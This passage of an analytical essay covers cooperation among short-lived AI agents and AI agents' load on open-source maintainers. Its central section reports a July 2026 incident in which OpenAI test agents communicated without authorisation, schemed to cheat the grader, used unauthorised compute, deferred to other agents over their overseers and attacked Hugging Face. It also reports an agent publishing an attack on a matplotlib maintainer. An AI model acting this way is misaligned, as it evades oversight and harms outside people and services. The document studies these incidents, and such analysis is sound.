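Claude's results show that cooperation can grow even when half the group is new in each generation. Inherited rules can partly make up for a short life, because a newcomer who has never been cheated can still know how to respond to a cheat if someone passes on the lesson. Other information can pass to newcomers in the same way. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) found that agents in a game about a shared natural environment did less damage when they could see how much was left and how well their neighbours' past actions had matched their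 promises.

A long life also gives an agent a personal reason to care about later rounds, which inherited rules can't replace. Agents in the donor game still had that reason. They had read in their instructions that the best-performing half would survive and continue playing, so each had some prospect of a future, unlike an agent that knows it will stop after one task.

It is also unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from passing on successful strategies. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may tend to rewrite advice in one direction, which would add up over ten generations even if survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule this out.

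To test for this problem, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and did not know how they earned their money. They differed only in their instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions reworded from those of one of the five most profitable agents.

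Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in a market that fined agents for wrong answers, but fell from 37 to 10 per cent in one that charged for the length of their output and ignored mistakes. In a comparison version that replaced agents at random, regardless of earnings, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. That rise could be due to chance, or rewording alone may tend to improve the instructions. Both markets ended far from 67 per cent, so choosing which instructions to copy clearly had an effect of its own.

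This study measured arithmetic rather than cooperation, but the second market shows how inheritance could harm a commons without any agent intending it. Accuracy fell there because careful working takes more text, and text cost money. If owners keep reusing the instructions that get tasks done most cheaply, lines about reporting broken pages or sparing reviewers' time could disappear in the same way.

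The criterion people use to select agents may matter more than how long each agent runs. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Celiktemel, Eichhorn and others in which instructions drifted towards free-riding when they spread according to each agent's own success, but stayed cooperative when they spread according to the success of whole groups.

### Changing only how long agents last

A direct test of the worry about short-lived agents would vary how long agents last, or how often new ones replace them, and keep everything else the same. A brief search of the literature found no such experiment with language models. Gupta and colleagues list population turnover as a subject for future work. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), which simulates agents with different moral outlooks, measures lifespan as a result rather than setting it as a condition. The donor game always replaced the least successful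 half of the group, so it can't show the effect of more or less turnover.

GovSim came closer with a test in which a fifth agent joined four others after three months, knowing nothing about what had happened before. With GPT-4o, the share of groups that survived fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it. But GovSim had instructed the newcomer to maximise its own profit and not to care about anyone else, so those instructions, rather than its being new, may have caused the damage.

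Liu (2026), in *Time Without Death*, ran a controlled experiment on turnover, but with simple programs that learn by trial and error. Agents were replaced at the same rate in two versions of the experiment, which differed only in what happened to a departing agent's skill. In one, its successor received a copy, while in the other, the skill was lost except for whatever the agent had put into a shared record. Individual agents ended up about equally skilled in both versions. Liu then gave complete beginners only the shared record. They scored 0.93 with the record from the version where skills were lost, and 0.50, no better than guessing, with the record from the version where successors received copies.

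Part of that result followed from the setup, because agents whose skills were copied wrote nothing down. In a further test, Liu made record-keeping a trait that burdened the agents that had it and could spread or die out. It mostly failed to spread, even when skills would otherwise be lost, because an agent that takes on this burden gets little benefit from the record it leaves. This is a reason to make record-keeping part of the task for AI agents that start without memory rather than count on them to choose it, although some did leave knowledge for others in July 2026.

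Liu's learning programs also cooperated more when they could expect more rounds. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rose from about 4 per cent when the chance of another round was 0.5 to 32 per cent when it was 0.9. A language model behaved less predictably. It defected heavily towards the end of a game of known length, but stopped doing so when Liu removed the game's name and gave the actions neutral labels. The model may have been recognising a textbook problem instead of reasoning about the last rounds, though Liu repeated the test only three times.

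GovSim could provide the missing test with small changes. Researchers could replace none, one or all of the five agents each month, choosing them at random and giving newcomers the same neutral instructions as the other agents. Some newcomers would receive a full log of earlier months and others nothing. Some would also know when they would leave. If newcomers with the log managed the lake as well as permanent agents, the problem with turnover would be lost knowledge, which a project can fix by keeping records. If agents with the log still overfished when they knew they were about to leave, the problem would be their lack of a stake in the lake.

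## The July 2026 message board: short-lived agents that helped one another

No experiment has isolated the effect of an agent's lifespan, but in July 2026 short-lived agents set up a commons. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each with a limited computing budget and a task to do alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files from 8 to 13 July. They were trying to cheat the test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

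In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents’ actions and written reasoning. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

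These agents started with all the features that make people worry about short-lived agents. Each would stop when it submitted its work or used up its budget. They had no common memory, no established names and no history with one another. Within days they had a shared record, names that others recognised and working teams, although each agent's future was as short as before.

### What the agents built

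The main board began with a request for ideas from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues sorted the board's contents by patterns in the text, so these totals are approximate:

| Type of entry, 7–13 July | Number |
|---|---|
| Answers, ideas, alerts and other information | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
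| Results and offers | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as plans and holds | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

The files included tools that any agent could use. The board also served as a memory. An agent's computing environment sometimes reset and erased its recent context, but its posts remained. Agents began backing up their notes there. One agent found messages that it did not remember sending.

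As the board grew, its main list became too long to read easily. On the evening of 9 July an agent created a separate mailbox for replies, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, created its own and posted instructions for using it. This time the practice spread. One agent copied it about seven minutes after a mailbox appeared, and by the end of 13 July mailboxes held about 19,500 messages.

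The agents also developed rules for sharing things that only one of them could safely change at a time. A task or file could have a named owner, and agents could use HOLD to tell others to leave something alone or VETO to block a proposal. In one team, a file that everyone needed disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to make changes. The agent with the copy looked up what had been done in a similar case, announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file when nobody did. The owner later returned, thanked it and agreed to hold off on making changes.

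Anyone could post under any name, and on the morning of 13 July an agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an unwanted response. About half an hour later, an agent published a cryptographic key that others could use to check its signature. At least 19 agents had posted keys within two and a half hours of the first one, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. Agents that found the board after 13 July took up the practice too.

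A signature shows that a message comes from whoever holds a particular key, but not who that is. One party can hold many keys, so signing would not have prevented a Sybil attack. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Contributing was easier than holding back

According to Wijk and colleagues, in most cases agents shared what they had found although doing so brought no clear benefit to their own task. Newcomers often took on some of the group's work without much deliberation about what they would gain. Explicit trades were rare. In one, an agent offered to run a monitoring process for another if the other did the same for it.

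The turnover calculation predicts the opposite for self-interested players. Newcomers also contributed much sooner than those in Ikariam, perhaps because they could read the group's customs and current projects as soon as they found the board.

The evidence on free-riding is weaker than it first appears, however. Wijk and colleagues say that an agent could have free-ridden by concentrating on its own task while urging others to do generally useful work, or by persuading agents with different tasks to work on its task. They did not notice agents doing either, although agents preferred work that also helped their own task, and a small fraction did only such work. Their description leaves out the simplest kind of free-rider, an agent that reads the board, takes what it needs and posts nothing. One of the twelve AI searches they ran across all the transcripts was for agents that helped others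 without clear benefit to themselves, but none was for free-riding.

The agents were less reliable when the group needed restraint. One agent noted in its reasoning that many others were violating a hold and had probably overloaded a queue, but it kept observing the hold itself. Another asked for objections to a risky proposal, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead. A third told others to leave something alone, but found that it had changed just before the agent was due to use it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a complaint that one agent's automatic updates kept blocking a shared queue and that the agent had ignored requests to pause.

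These problems all involve common-pool resources, whereas the files and discoveries were public goods. An agent could contribute to the public goods by posting something it had already made, but to respect a hold it had to stop working while its budget ran down. A few anecdotes can't show how often agents broke the rules, but they suggest that agents' generosity in sharing is poor evidence that they will restrain themselves.

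### Giving at the end of a run

About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent announced that it had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its research by posting a file of its findings and unfinished projects. The new agent used the notes to avoid repeating a check, and went on to coordinate hundreds of other agents. Several other agents also passed on what they knew as their runs ended. As in Liu's simulations, agents gained little from the records they kept, but the agents on the message board kept records anyway.

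Some agents took much greater risks. They wanted to learn how the test would be graded, but grading began only after an agent had submitted its work and stopped. A few therefore arranged for information to reach the board after that point, even though they would never see it and a mistake could make them fail their own task. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "So diagnostics not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add."

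Many of the first agents to try this had nearly used up their budgets. Later, the founder's successor assigned recruiters to look for others in that position. About a dozen agents gave one recruit suggestions, files or corrections, and after the recruit submitted its work, the board received a small piece of information about the grading.

A short future made such gifts cheaper. Suppose that an agent has a probability p of completing its task if it takes no risks, and that an experiment has a probability r of ruining its run. If a completed task is worth 1, the experiment costs the agent

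r × p

on average. With r = 0.5, an agent that has a 60 per cent chance of success gives up 0.3. An agent that is nearly out of time and has a 2 per cent chance gives up only 0.01.

Now suppose the result would raise 300 other agents' chances of success by one percentage point each, or three extra completed tasks on average. If the agent values another agent's success at w times its own, it should run the experiment when 3w > rp. The agent with good prospects needs a w above 0.1, while the agent with poor prospects needs only a w above 1/300. An agent that doesn't care about others still has no reason to take part, but at the end of a run even slight concern is enough.

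This differs from the games in which models stopped cooperating in the last round, where a player raised its own final score by defecting or holding back a unit. An agent can't keep unused computing time after it stops. A short future removes the threat of later punishment, but it can also mean that an agent loses almost nothing by giving away something it has no other use for. In ordinary use, somebody has to pay for the extra computing time. Here it was OpenAI, which had not agreed to let the group use its computing for their projects.

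Time left and prospects of success usually fall together, but they came apart in some of the cases that Wijk and colleagues describe:

| Agent | Budget left | View of its own task | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49903 | Nearly finished | Likely to succeed | Withdrew its experiment |
| KAM1196A | Some | Damaged by an earlier mistake | Promised, stalled, then apparently agreed |
| EARLY[big] | Very large | Almost worthless | Agreed after pressure |

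Agent 49903 had come up with the idea of sending information after submission, and other agents had taken risks to try it. Near the end of its own run, it prepared a more ambitious version of the experiment. It then estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might have over a 20 per cent chance of ruining its task. It deleted the experiment minutes before submitting its work.

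EARLY[big] still had a very large budget, and in its reasoning it first objected that stopping early would forfeit its chance of success. Other agents urged it to go ahead. It concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues could not establish how the experiment went.

These two cases suggest that what an agent had to lose mattered more than how long it had left. They are only two cases, though, and the investigators did not measure how willingness to take risks changed over a run. Recruiters looked for agents near their end, so the number of volunteers among them does not show that they were more willing than others.

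KAM1196A promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that its own task was already worth nothing and that the result could "save hundreds". KAM1196A then reasoned about fairness and its promise, and seems to have run the experiment, although the investigators are not sure.

Some experiments ended badly for the agents that ran them. One agent with little budget left tried a risty test on its own computing environment, and its transcript ends immediately afterwards. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped within five minutes during another series of tests, although Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that the tests were the cause.

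The agents also had more to lose than they thought. Many had found an answer by cheating and assumed that the grader would read their transcripts and reject it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts, so these agents could have passed by submitting those answers, and some that gave up on their own tasks may have failed unnecessarily.

### Relying on AI to read the transcripts

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the investigators had six days at OpenAI. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and the investigators checked selected passages themselves.

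Wijk and colleagues warn that these AI analysts made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so they may have made the agents seem better motivated or better coordinated than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. These problems matter most for claims about motives, such as altruism, and less for the 429 signed messages, because the analysts checked those signatures against the published keys.

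The records are fairly complete. The investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages from the period to an agent in their collection with reasonable confidence. But the collection contains only agents that had some contact with the board or the attack, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI started, so it can't show whether the rest would have been equally helpful if they had found the board.

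There are fewer records of how runs ended. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Most of them would not have known they were about to stop, so they had no chance to hand over their work or become more selfish.

### Why the agents helped

Self-interest is enough to explain much of the cooperation. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these 198 included 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents working on them had a common goal, since a way to fool the grader on one task might work on all of them, and an agent that helped to find one could use it too.

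Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst list the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the grader | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group, or returning a favour | 21 |

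The investigators did not check these labels in detail, but the labels fit a group in which most members expected to gain something themselves. A common goal does not fully explain the cooperation, because any one of the 1,200 agents could have let the others do the searching, and selfish strategies took over much smaller groups in the simulations by Willis and colleagues. A common goal also does not explain why an agent would risk its run for information that would arrive after it had stopped.

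Hopeless tasks help explain why agents took those risks, because an agent that expects to fail has little to lose by taking part. But having little to lose is not in itself a reason to help others. Such an agent could instead have submitted what it had and stopped.

*Liquid intelligence*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests that the agents cooperated because they were dealing with copies of themselves, which are likely to make similar choices. The post also argues that a general concern for human values would not explain why the agents helped one another but not the people running the company.

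Some of the evidence fits this idea. Nearly all the agents ran on one model, and some with identical tasks formed teams of what they called exact duplicates. The agents also understood one another's very terse messages, perhaps because they had similar knowledge and problems. But similarity could have made cooperation easier without being the motive for it. The investigation does not compare how agents treated copies of their own model with how they treated agents running on the other model. That comparison would help, especially if the agents could not tell from the messages which model had written them.

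Pressure from other agents clearly affected some decisions. While the founder's successor was active, it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it doubted an action was authorised, then carried on after another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. KAM1196A's reasoning includes the words "We should obey collective."

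Pressure can't be the whole explanation, because agents began running risky experiments on 9 July, before the coordinator appointed recruiters for that work. But it does make it doubtful that the agents in some of the later cases volunteered. An agent that treats any confident message as an instruction may give up its own task without valuing the group at all.

Training could explain both the helping and the obedience. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings, but the investigators had no mandate to examine how training had shaped them. OpenAI did examine this, and says in a separate technical report that it had trained the research model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. In some training tasks, a model could delegate work to other agents through an official tool. OpenAI believes the models carried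 this habit over to tasks without the tool.

OpenAI's review of one training run that contributed to the research model partly supports this. Unauthorised communication was about as common late in the run as early on, but its more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI also found cases in which training had rewarded improvised communication. Another LessWrong post, *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, explains the riskier experiments with the hypothesis that agents rewarded in training for what a group achieves may learn to give up their own reward when the group gains more.

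Training to work with other agents is the most promising explanation for help that brought the helper nothing, but nobody has published the comparison that would test it. Researchers would give the same tasks and a harmless shared board to two versions of a model, one trained to work with other agents and one not. If only the first version helped others to its own disadvantage, the July agents' behavior would be weak evidence about short-lived agents in general. It would still show that agents can cooperate without a long future if a developer trains them to.

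### Whose commons the agents looked after

The agents' cooperation caused problems for other people. Before the July board existed, agents in earlier runs had been exchanging messages through a shared service that supplied software to many of OpenAI's research projects. According to OpenAI, their sustained heavy use made the service unavailable on 4 July. The company took it offline and later rebuilt it, which erased the messages. Four days later, different agents began exchanging messages on the new version.

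Hugging Face is a commons for a much larger group, since many developers rely on the models and data that others share there. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff worked around the clock, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. The company advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution and apologised for the disruption. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models or datasets.

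The people who were harmed had no say on the board. A HOLD protected a group member's work, and an agent that had caused confusion with a false alarm apologised to the other agents. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did. The group would probably have done less harm if more of its agents had been free-riders.

A few agents took outsiders into account. One asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. OpenAI quotes agents that saw what the group was doing, judged it unethical and declined to join. But such objections rarely changed what the agents did. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours joined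 the attack, some only briefly.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation), Anderson describes another case in which agents worked together against an outsider's interests. Agents built on Anthropic's models coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious software.

Agents can contribute to a commons their own group shares without protecting one that serves others. In GovSim, only the agents that fished in the lake depended on it, so anything that helped the group also helped the lake. On the July board, the files and tools belonged to one group, but the systems the agents disrupted served many others. This group would have scored highly on a test that measures only how much agents give to one another.

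The agents' instructions and the software around them seem to have greatly affected how the agents treated outsiders. After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model breaks into infrastructure during the same kind of task. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt (standing instructions) and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT service, protections that OpenAI had not used in the July test.

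## Open-source projects that receive work from AI agents

The agents on the July board looked after files and tools that only they used. An open-source project publishes software that anyone can use and change, so an agent that works on one contributes to something that mostly serves outsiders. The project's code and documentation are public goods. The time its maintainers have to review changes and decide which to accept is a common-pool resource. That time renews each week, much as the fish in GovSim's lake did each month, but only while the maintainers are willing to continue.

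### Cheap submissions and costly reviews

AI has made contributions much easier to create but, as GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) points out, no easier to review. A contributor to the software company Modular's forum gave an example in *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*. Writing two small functions by hand, with tests, would take him about an hour, while asking an AI for them and checking the draft would take about five minutes. If the project turned out not to want the functions, its maintainers would have the same reviewing to do either way.

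Suppose an accepted change is worth two hours of the submitter's time, perhaps as a line on a CV, and a rejected one is worth nothing. If each attempt takes an hour, submitting makes sense only when the chance of acceptance is above 50 per cent. If it takes five minutes, a chance of about 4 per cent, or 1 in 24, is enough. Now suppose each review takes half an hour. At these minimum acceptance rates, the maintainers spend one hour per accepted change in the first case and 12 hours in the second. With ten hours a week for reviewing, they could accept ten changes in the first case and fewer than one in the second.

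The agent's lifespan doesn't enter into this calculation, but a lasting reputation would. If each rejection damages the submitter's standing by the equivalent of an hour's work, a five-minute submission with a chance p of acceptance makes sense only when, in minutes,

120p > 5 + 60(1−p),

which means p has to be above 0.36. Submitters who can come back under a new name avoid that loss, and for them the threshold drops back to about 4 per cent.

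### curl and its security reports

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full-time, but other members of the seven-person security team may have only three hours a week for it. In 2019 curl began to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. By July 2025, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), the programme had paid out more than $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws.

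By then it was also attracting many bad reports. About 20 per cent of that year's reports were what Stenberg calls AI slop, and only about 5 per cent of all reports described a real vulnerability. To discourage bad reports, he added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, a news site for free-software developers, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Those he banned could open a new account the next day, which is the simplest form of whitewashing. Public shaming worked to some degree. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowers a user's reputation after a bad one, but Stenberg thought this would deter only people with established accounts.

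Three or four people spent 30 minutes to three hours each on every report, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. The table assumes 3.5 person-hours per report. It combines the figures from July 2025 with those in two later posts, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) and *The pressure* (2026).

| Period | Reports per week | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Checking per week | Checking per confirmed vulnerability |
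|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 2 | 5% | 7 hours | 70 hours |
| Spring 2026 | 7 | 15% | 24.5 hours | 23 hours |

Reports became three times as likely to be correct, and the work of checking them more than tripled. The total work probably grew by more than that, because each confirmed vulnerability also needs a patch and a public advisory, and the number of confirmed vulnerabilities each week rose about tenfold.

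The change came soon after curl stopped paying rewards on 31 January 2026, when it also left HackerOne for GitHub. Two weeks later, Stenberg wrote in a weekly email to curl's developers (February 2026) that reports had become less frequent, though junk was still arriving. curl went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. By April the junk was no longer a problem, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. On one day in May, curl received 18 reports, which Stenberg noted (May 2026) had been two months' worth two years earlier.

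Accurate reports put more pressure on the maintainers than junk had, because the maintainers felt obliged to act on them. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on security reports, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. curl then accepted no vulnerability reports in July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg says that the maintainers felt relief within days. They took holidays, reviewed changes that had been waiting, filled gaps in the documentation and worked on neglected parts of the code. The reports had been displacing this work, which included the kind of upkeep that people worry short-lived agents will neglect.

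The reports kept coming in the autumn. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced that the October release would fix 22 security flaws, one of them the first of high severity since 2023. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for flaws, sent curl 45 reported vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

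- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

### What the reports were worth

Forty-one of those 45 reports identified something that needed fixing. By November 2026, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as many as the reward programme had found in its first six years. Stenberg wrote that autumn that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months, so it probably helped to find the high-severity flaw too. Some AI-assisted reports had been good even when the junk was at its worst. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a Swedish news site's report that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections.

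The benefit extends well beyond curl. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries in its first tests. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic between servers, commented on one of Stenberg's posts that the project was clearing a backlog of minor bugs, some more than ten years old. He expected fewer bug reports and emergency releases afterwards. If he is right, some of the overload is one-time work that will save reviewing time later.

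Stenberg is less sure that the flood will end. curl's developers add new flaws as they fix old ones, and whenever the project announces a fix, people with AI tools immediately search it for mistakes. He also says many recent findings depend on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use, and that treating those as vulnerabilities makes work for everyone without protecting any users. curl now classes more of them as ordinary bugs.

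### The rejected change to matplotlib

Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, had received so many AI-written contributions that it required a human to review and submit them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Online harassment is entering its AI era* (2026). On 10 February 2026, an agent using the account crabby-rathbun (2026) opened a small pull request that replaced one way of stacking columns of numbers with another, which might have made the code slightly faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request.

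Willison (2026) noted that the agent had picked a task that the project labelled "Good first issue". Buccigrossi, in *An AI Agent “Helped”, Got Rejected, and Retaliated*, explains that Shambaugh creates some easy tasks to encourage new developers to join. The easy task, like the review that followed, was a resource that other people needed. An agent that completes such a task gives the project a few lines of code but uses up a chance to train somebody.

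The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh personally, and later published an apology. Its owner came forward anonymously and said they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software. They said they had not told it to attack anyone and had not read the post before it appeared. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* gives a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20 per cent that the owner directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was pretending to be an agent.

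This agent was not short-lived in most of the ways that matter here. It began each session afresh, but it had memory files, its own GitHub account and a blog, and the pull request, attack and apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity. Its instructions are a likelier cause of the attack than its lifespan. They included "Don't stand down" and described it as a scientific programming god, though the agent could edit the file and may have written some of the lines itself. The owner kept it running for six days after the attack and has never been publicly identified, so the owner had little to lose if the agent's lasting name was damaged. The account went inactive after Shambaugh asked the owner to shut the agent down. He asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record.

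### How often projects accept agents' work

These cases became known because something went wrong. AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, gives a broader view. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that it contains 932,791 pull requests. Most research uses a smaller set of 33,596 from 2,807 projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. OpenAI's Codex accounts for 21,799 of these, and Copilot and Devin for nearly 5,000 each.

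Reported acceptance rates for coding agents' pull requests depend largely on which pull requests a study counts. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), projects with at least 500 stars accepted 6,774 of 11,048 pull requests, or 61 per cent. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which covers only bug fixes and leaves out Codex, reports that projects rejected 46 per cent. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives Copilot an acceptance rate of 45 per cent. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives it 68 per cent, but counts only closed pull requests that somebody other than the creator had reviewed or commented on.

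Agents do better with upkeep than with new features. *A Task-Level Evaluation* found higher acceptance rates for documentation and for the scripts that build and test software, and projects accepted 92 per cent of Codex's documentation changes. This suggests that agents can do work like updating the stale documentation page well enough when somebody asks them to, but we can't tell from acceptance rates whether they would do it unasked.

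Projects accept agents' work less often than people's. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a comparison by Li and colleagues in which agents had lower acceptance rates than humans in the same popular projects. It also cites Watanabe and colleagues, who found that pull requests made with Claude Code were accepted less often than others that the same people had submitted to the same projects without it. Since the submitters were the same, this second gap can't come only from careless people being more likely to use agents.

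In another study that *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites, Ehsani and colleagues sorted rejected pull requests by hand. Most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the code did not build or pass its tests. Abandonment could mean that reviewers ran out of time, but reviewers also drop changes that don't interest them.

AIDev is a poor measure of how much unwanted work projects receive. Copilot usually starts when a maintainer assigns it a task, so maintainers requested many of its pull requests. The dataset also relies on bot accounts, labels and similar traces to identify agents' work, so it will miss changes that an agent wrote and a person submitted without saying so. matplotlib's rule could increase the number of these undisclosed changes. Acceptance rates are also a poor measure of reviewing time, since a maintainer may spend longer on an accepted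 change than on an obviously wrong one.

### People who contribute once

Many people also contribute once and leave, and projects have always spent time on them. Of the 43 people who wrote code for curl 8.22.0, released in 2026, 29 were new. That figure shows how much a healthy project relies on newcomers, but it doesn't show how many of the 29 will return or how many had help from AI.

Maintainers may spend more time on a first contribution than it is worth because some newcomers stay. Suppose helping a newcomer takes two hours more than the change is worth, and one newcomer in 20 becomes a regular who later saves the maintainers 100 hours. The expected return is five hours per newcomer, so the help is worth giving. If no submitter ever came back, the maintainers would lose those two hours even when the submission was polite and competent.

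In a discussion of a *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, a participant wrote that most newcomers who use AI to write their contributions never return, and often don't address reviewers' comments. The participant guessed that these newcomers wanted to improve their CVs. This is one person's impression, and the AIDev studies above measure what happens to each pull request but don't track whether the person behind it returned. Researchers could find out by following first-time contributors who do and don't use AI for a year, and counting how many fix problems in their own earlier changes.

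An agent can return if somebody arranges it, as GitHub has for Copilot, and its owner can add lessons from the review to its standing instructions. But a maintainer can't tell in advance whether an unknown owner will do so.

### How much of the overload comes from short lives

curl's experience in 2026 points to volume as the main cause. The reports had become mostly accurate, and the maintainers were more overloaded than before. OSS-Scanner belongs to a large company that will be around to answer questions, and curl had asked to join, yet its one email still produced more than a month's worth of reports at the spring rate. Eleven of the bugs it had found remained unfixed when Stenberg wrote about it. Scanning by an agent that ran for years would have used up just as much of the maintainers' time.

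Knowing who was behind the scanner did help the maintainers. The 45 reports came in one archive, so Stenberg could release them to his colleagues over several days. He also wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. He had neither option with hundreds of unconnected reporters, each with a free account.

Payment to reporters was not the whole explanation either. The number of reports fell after the rewards ended, then rose well above its old level while reporters were still unpaid. Ending the rewards may have driven away some people who sent junk, but AI tools were improving over the same months. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend, so better tools probably explain more of the rise in quality than curl's decision does.

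The people who send reports, junk or good, don't have to supply the time to review them. The volume of reports is therefore a problem of incentives as well as numbers. If reporters had to supply an hour of reviewing with every report, reviewing time would grow with the number of reports.

Short lives could still add to the burden in smaller ways. An instance that knows nothing of other instances' work is more likely to duplicate it, and one that has stopped can't reply to a reviewer. Ehsani and colleagues found many duplicates among rejected pull requests, but people also duplicate one another's work and ignore comments. A project could test this by giving the same tasks to two sets of agents with the same model and owner, and letting only one set see the other open pull requests and answer comments. The difference in reviewing time would be the burden added by starting fresh and stopping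 early.

### Making newcomers prove themselves

Many of the projects' responses apply to new contributors. The SciPy proposal would forbid first-time contributors to submit AI-written code. The discussion also quotes the policy of mypy, a tool that checks Python programs, which is to close pull requests from new contributors if an AI generated most of the code with little human input. NumPy, a library that much scientific Python software builds on, planned a milder approach. It would ask first-time contributors to introduce themselves and say how they use NumPy.

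Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, argued in early 2026 that AI had removed the natural barrier that had let projects trust people by default. He introduced a system called Vouch, which makes the distinction between known and unknown people explicit. A person can contribute only after someone the project already trusts vouches for them. Contributors can also denounce a user, which blocks that user. Each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds.

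Vouch's documentation describes it as an experimental system that Ghostty uses. Projects can also use one another's lists, so a person trusted in one can start work in another without a new introduction. This gives the system the trusted starting point that Cheng and Friedman showed a reputation measure needs. But one person who vouches carelessly or dishonestly could let in a thousand fake accounts, and shared lists would spread that mistake to other projects. They would also spread unfair denunciations, which could shut people out of projects they had never contacted.

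The burden of vouching falls on honest newcomers, as in Friedman and Resnick's convention of paying dues, and most heavily on those who don't know anyone in the project. Like dues, vouching gives owners of agents a reason to keep one name. It does less to limit the volume of work, because a person who has been admitted can still run a hundred agents, and the maintainers have to review whatever those agents submit unless the project also limits the number. To find out how much time vouching saves, a project would have to record reviewing hours before and after vouching began, along with the time people spend on vouching and the number of newcomers who give up.

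### Other ways to save reviewing time

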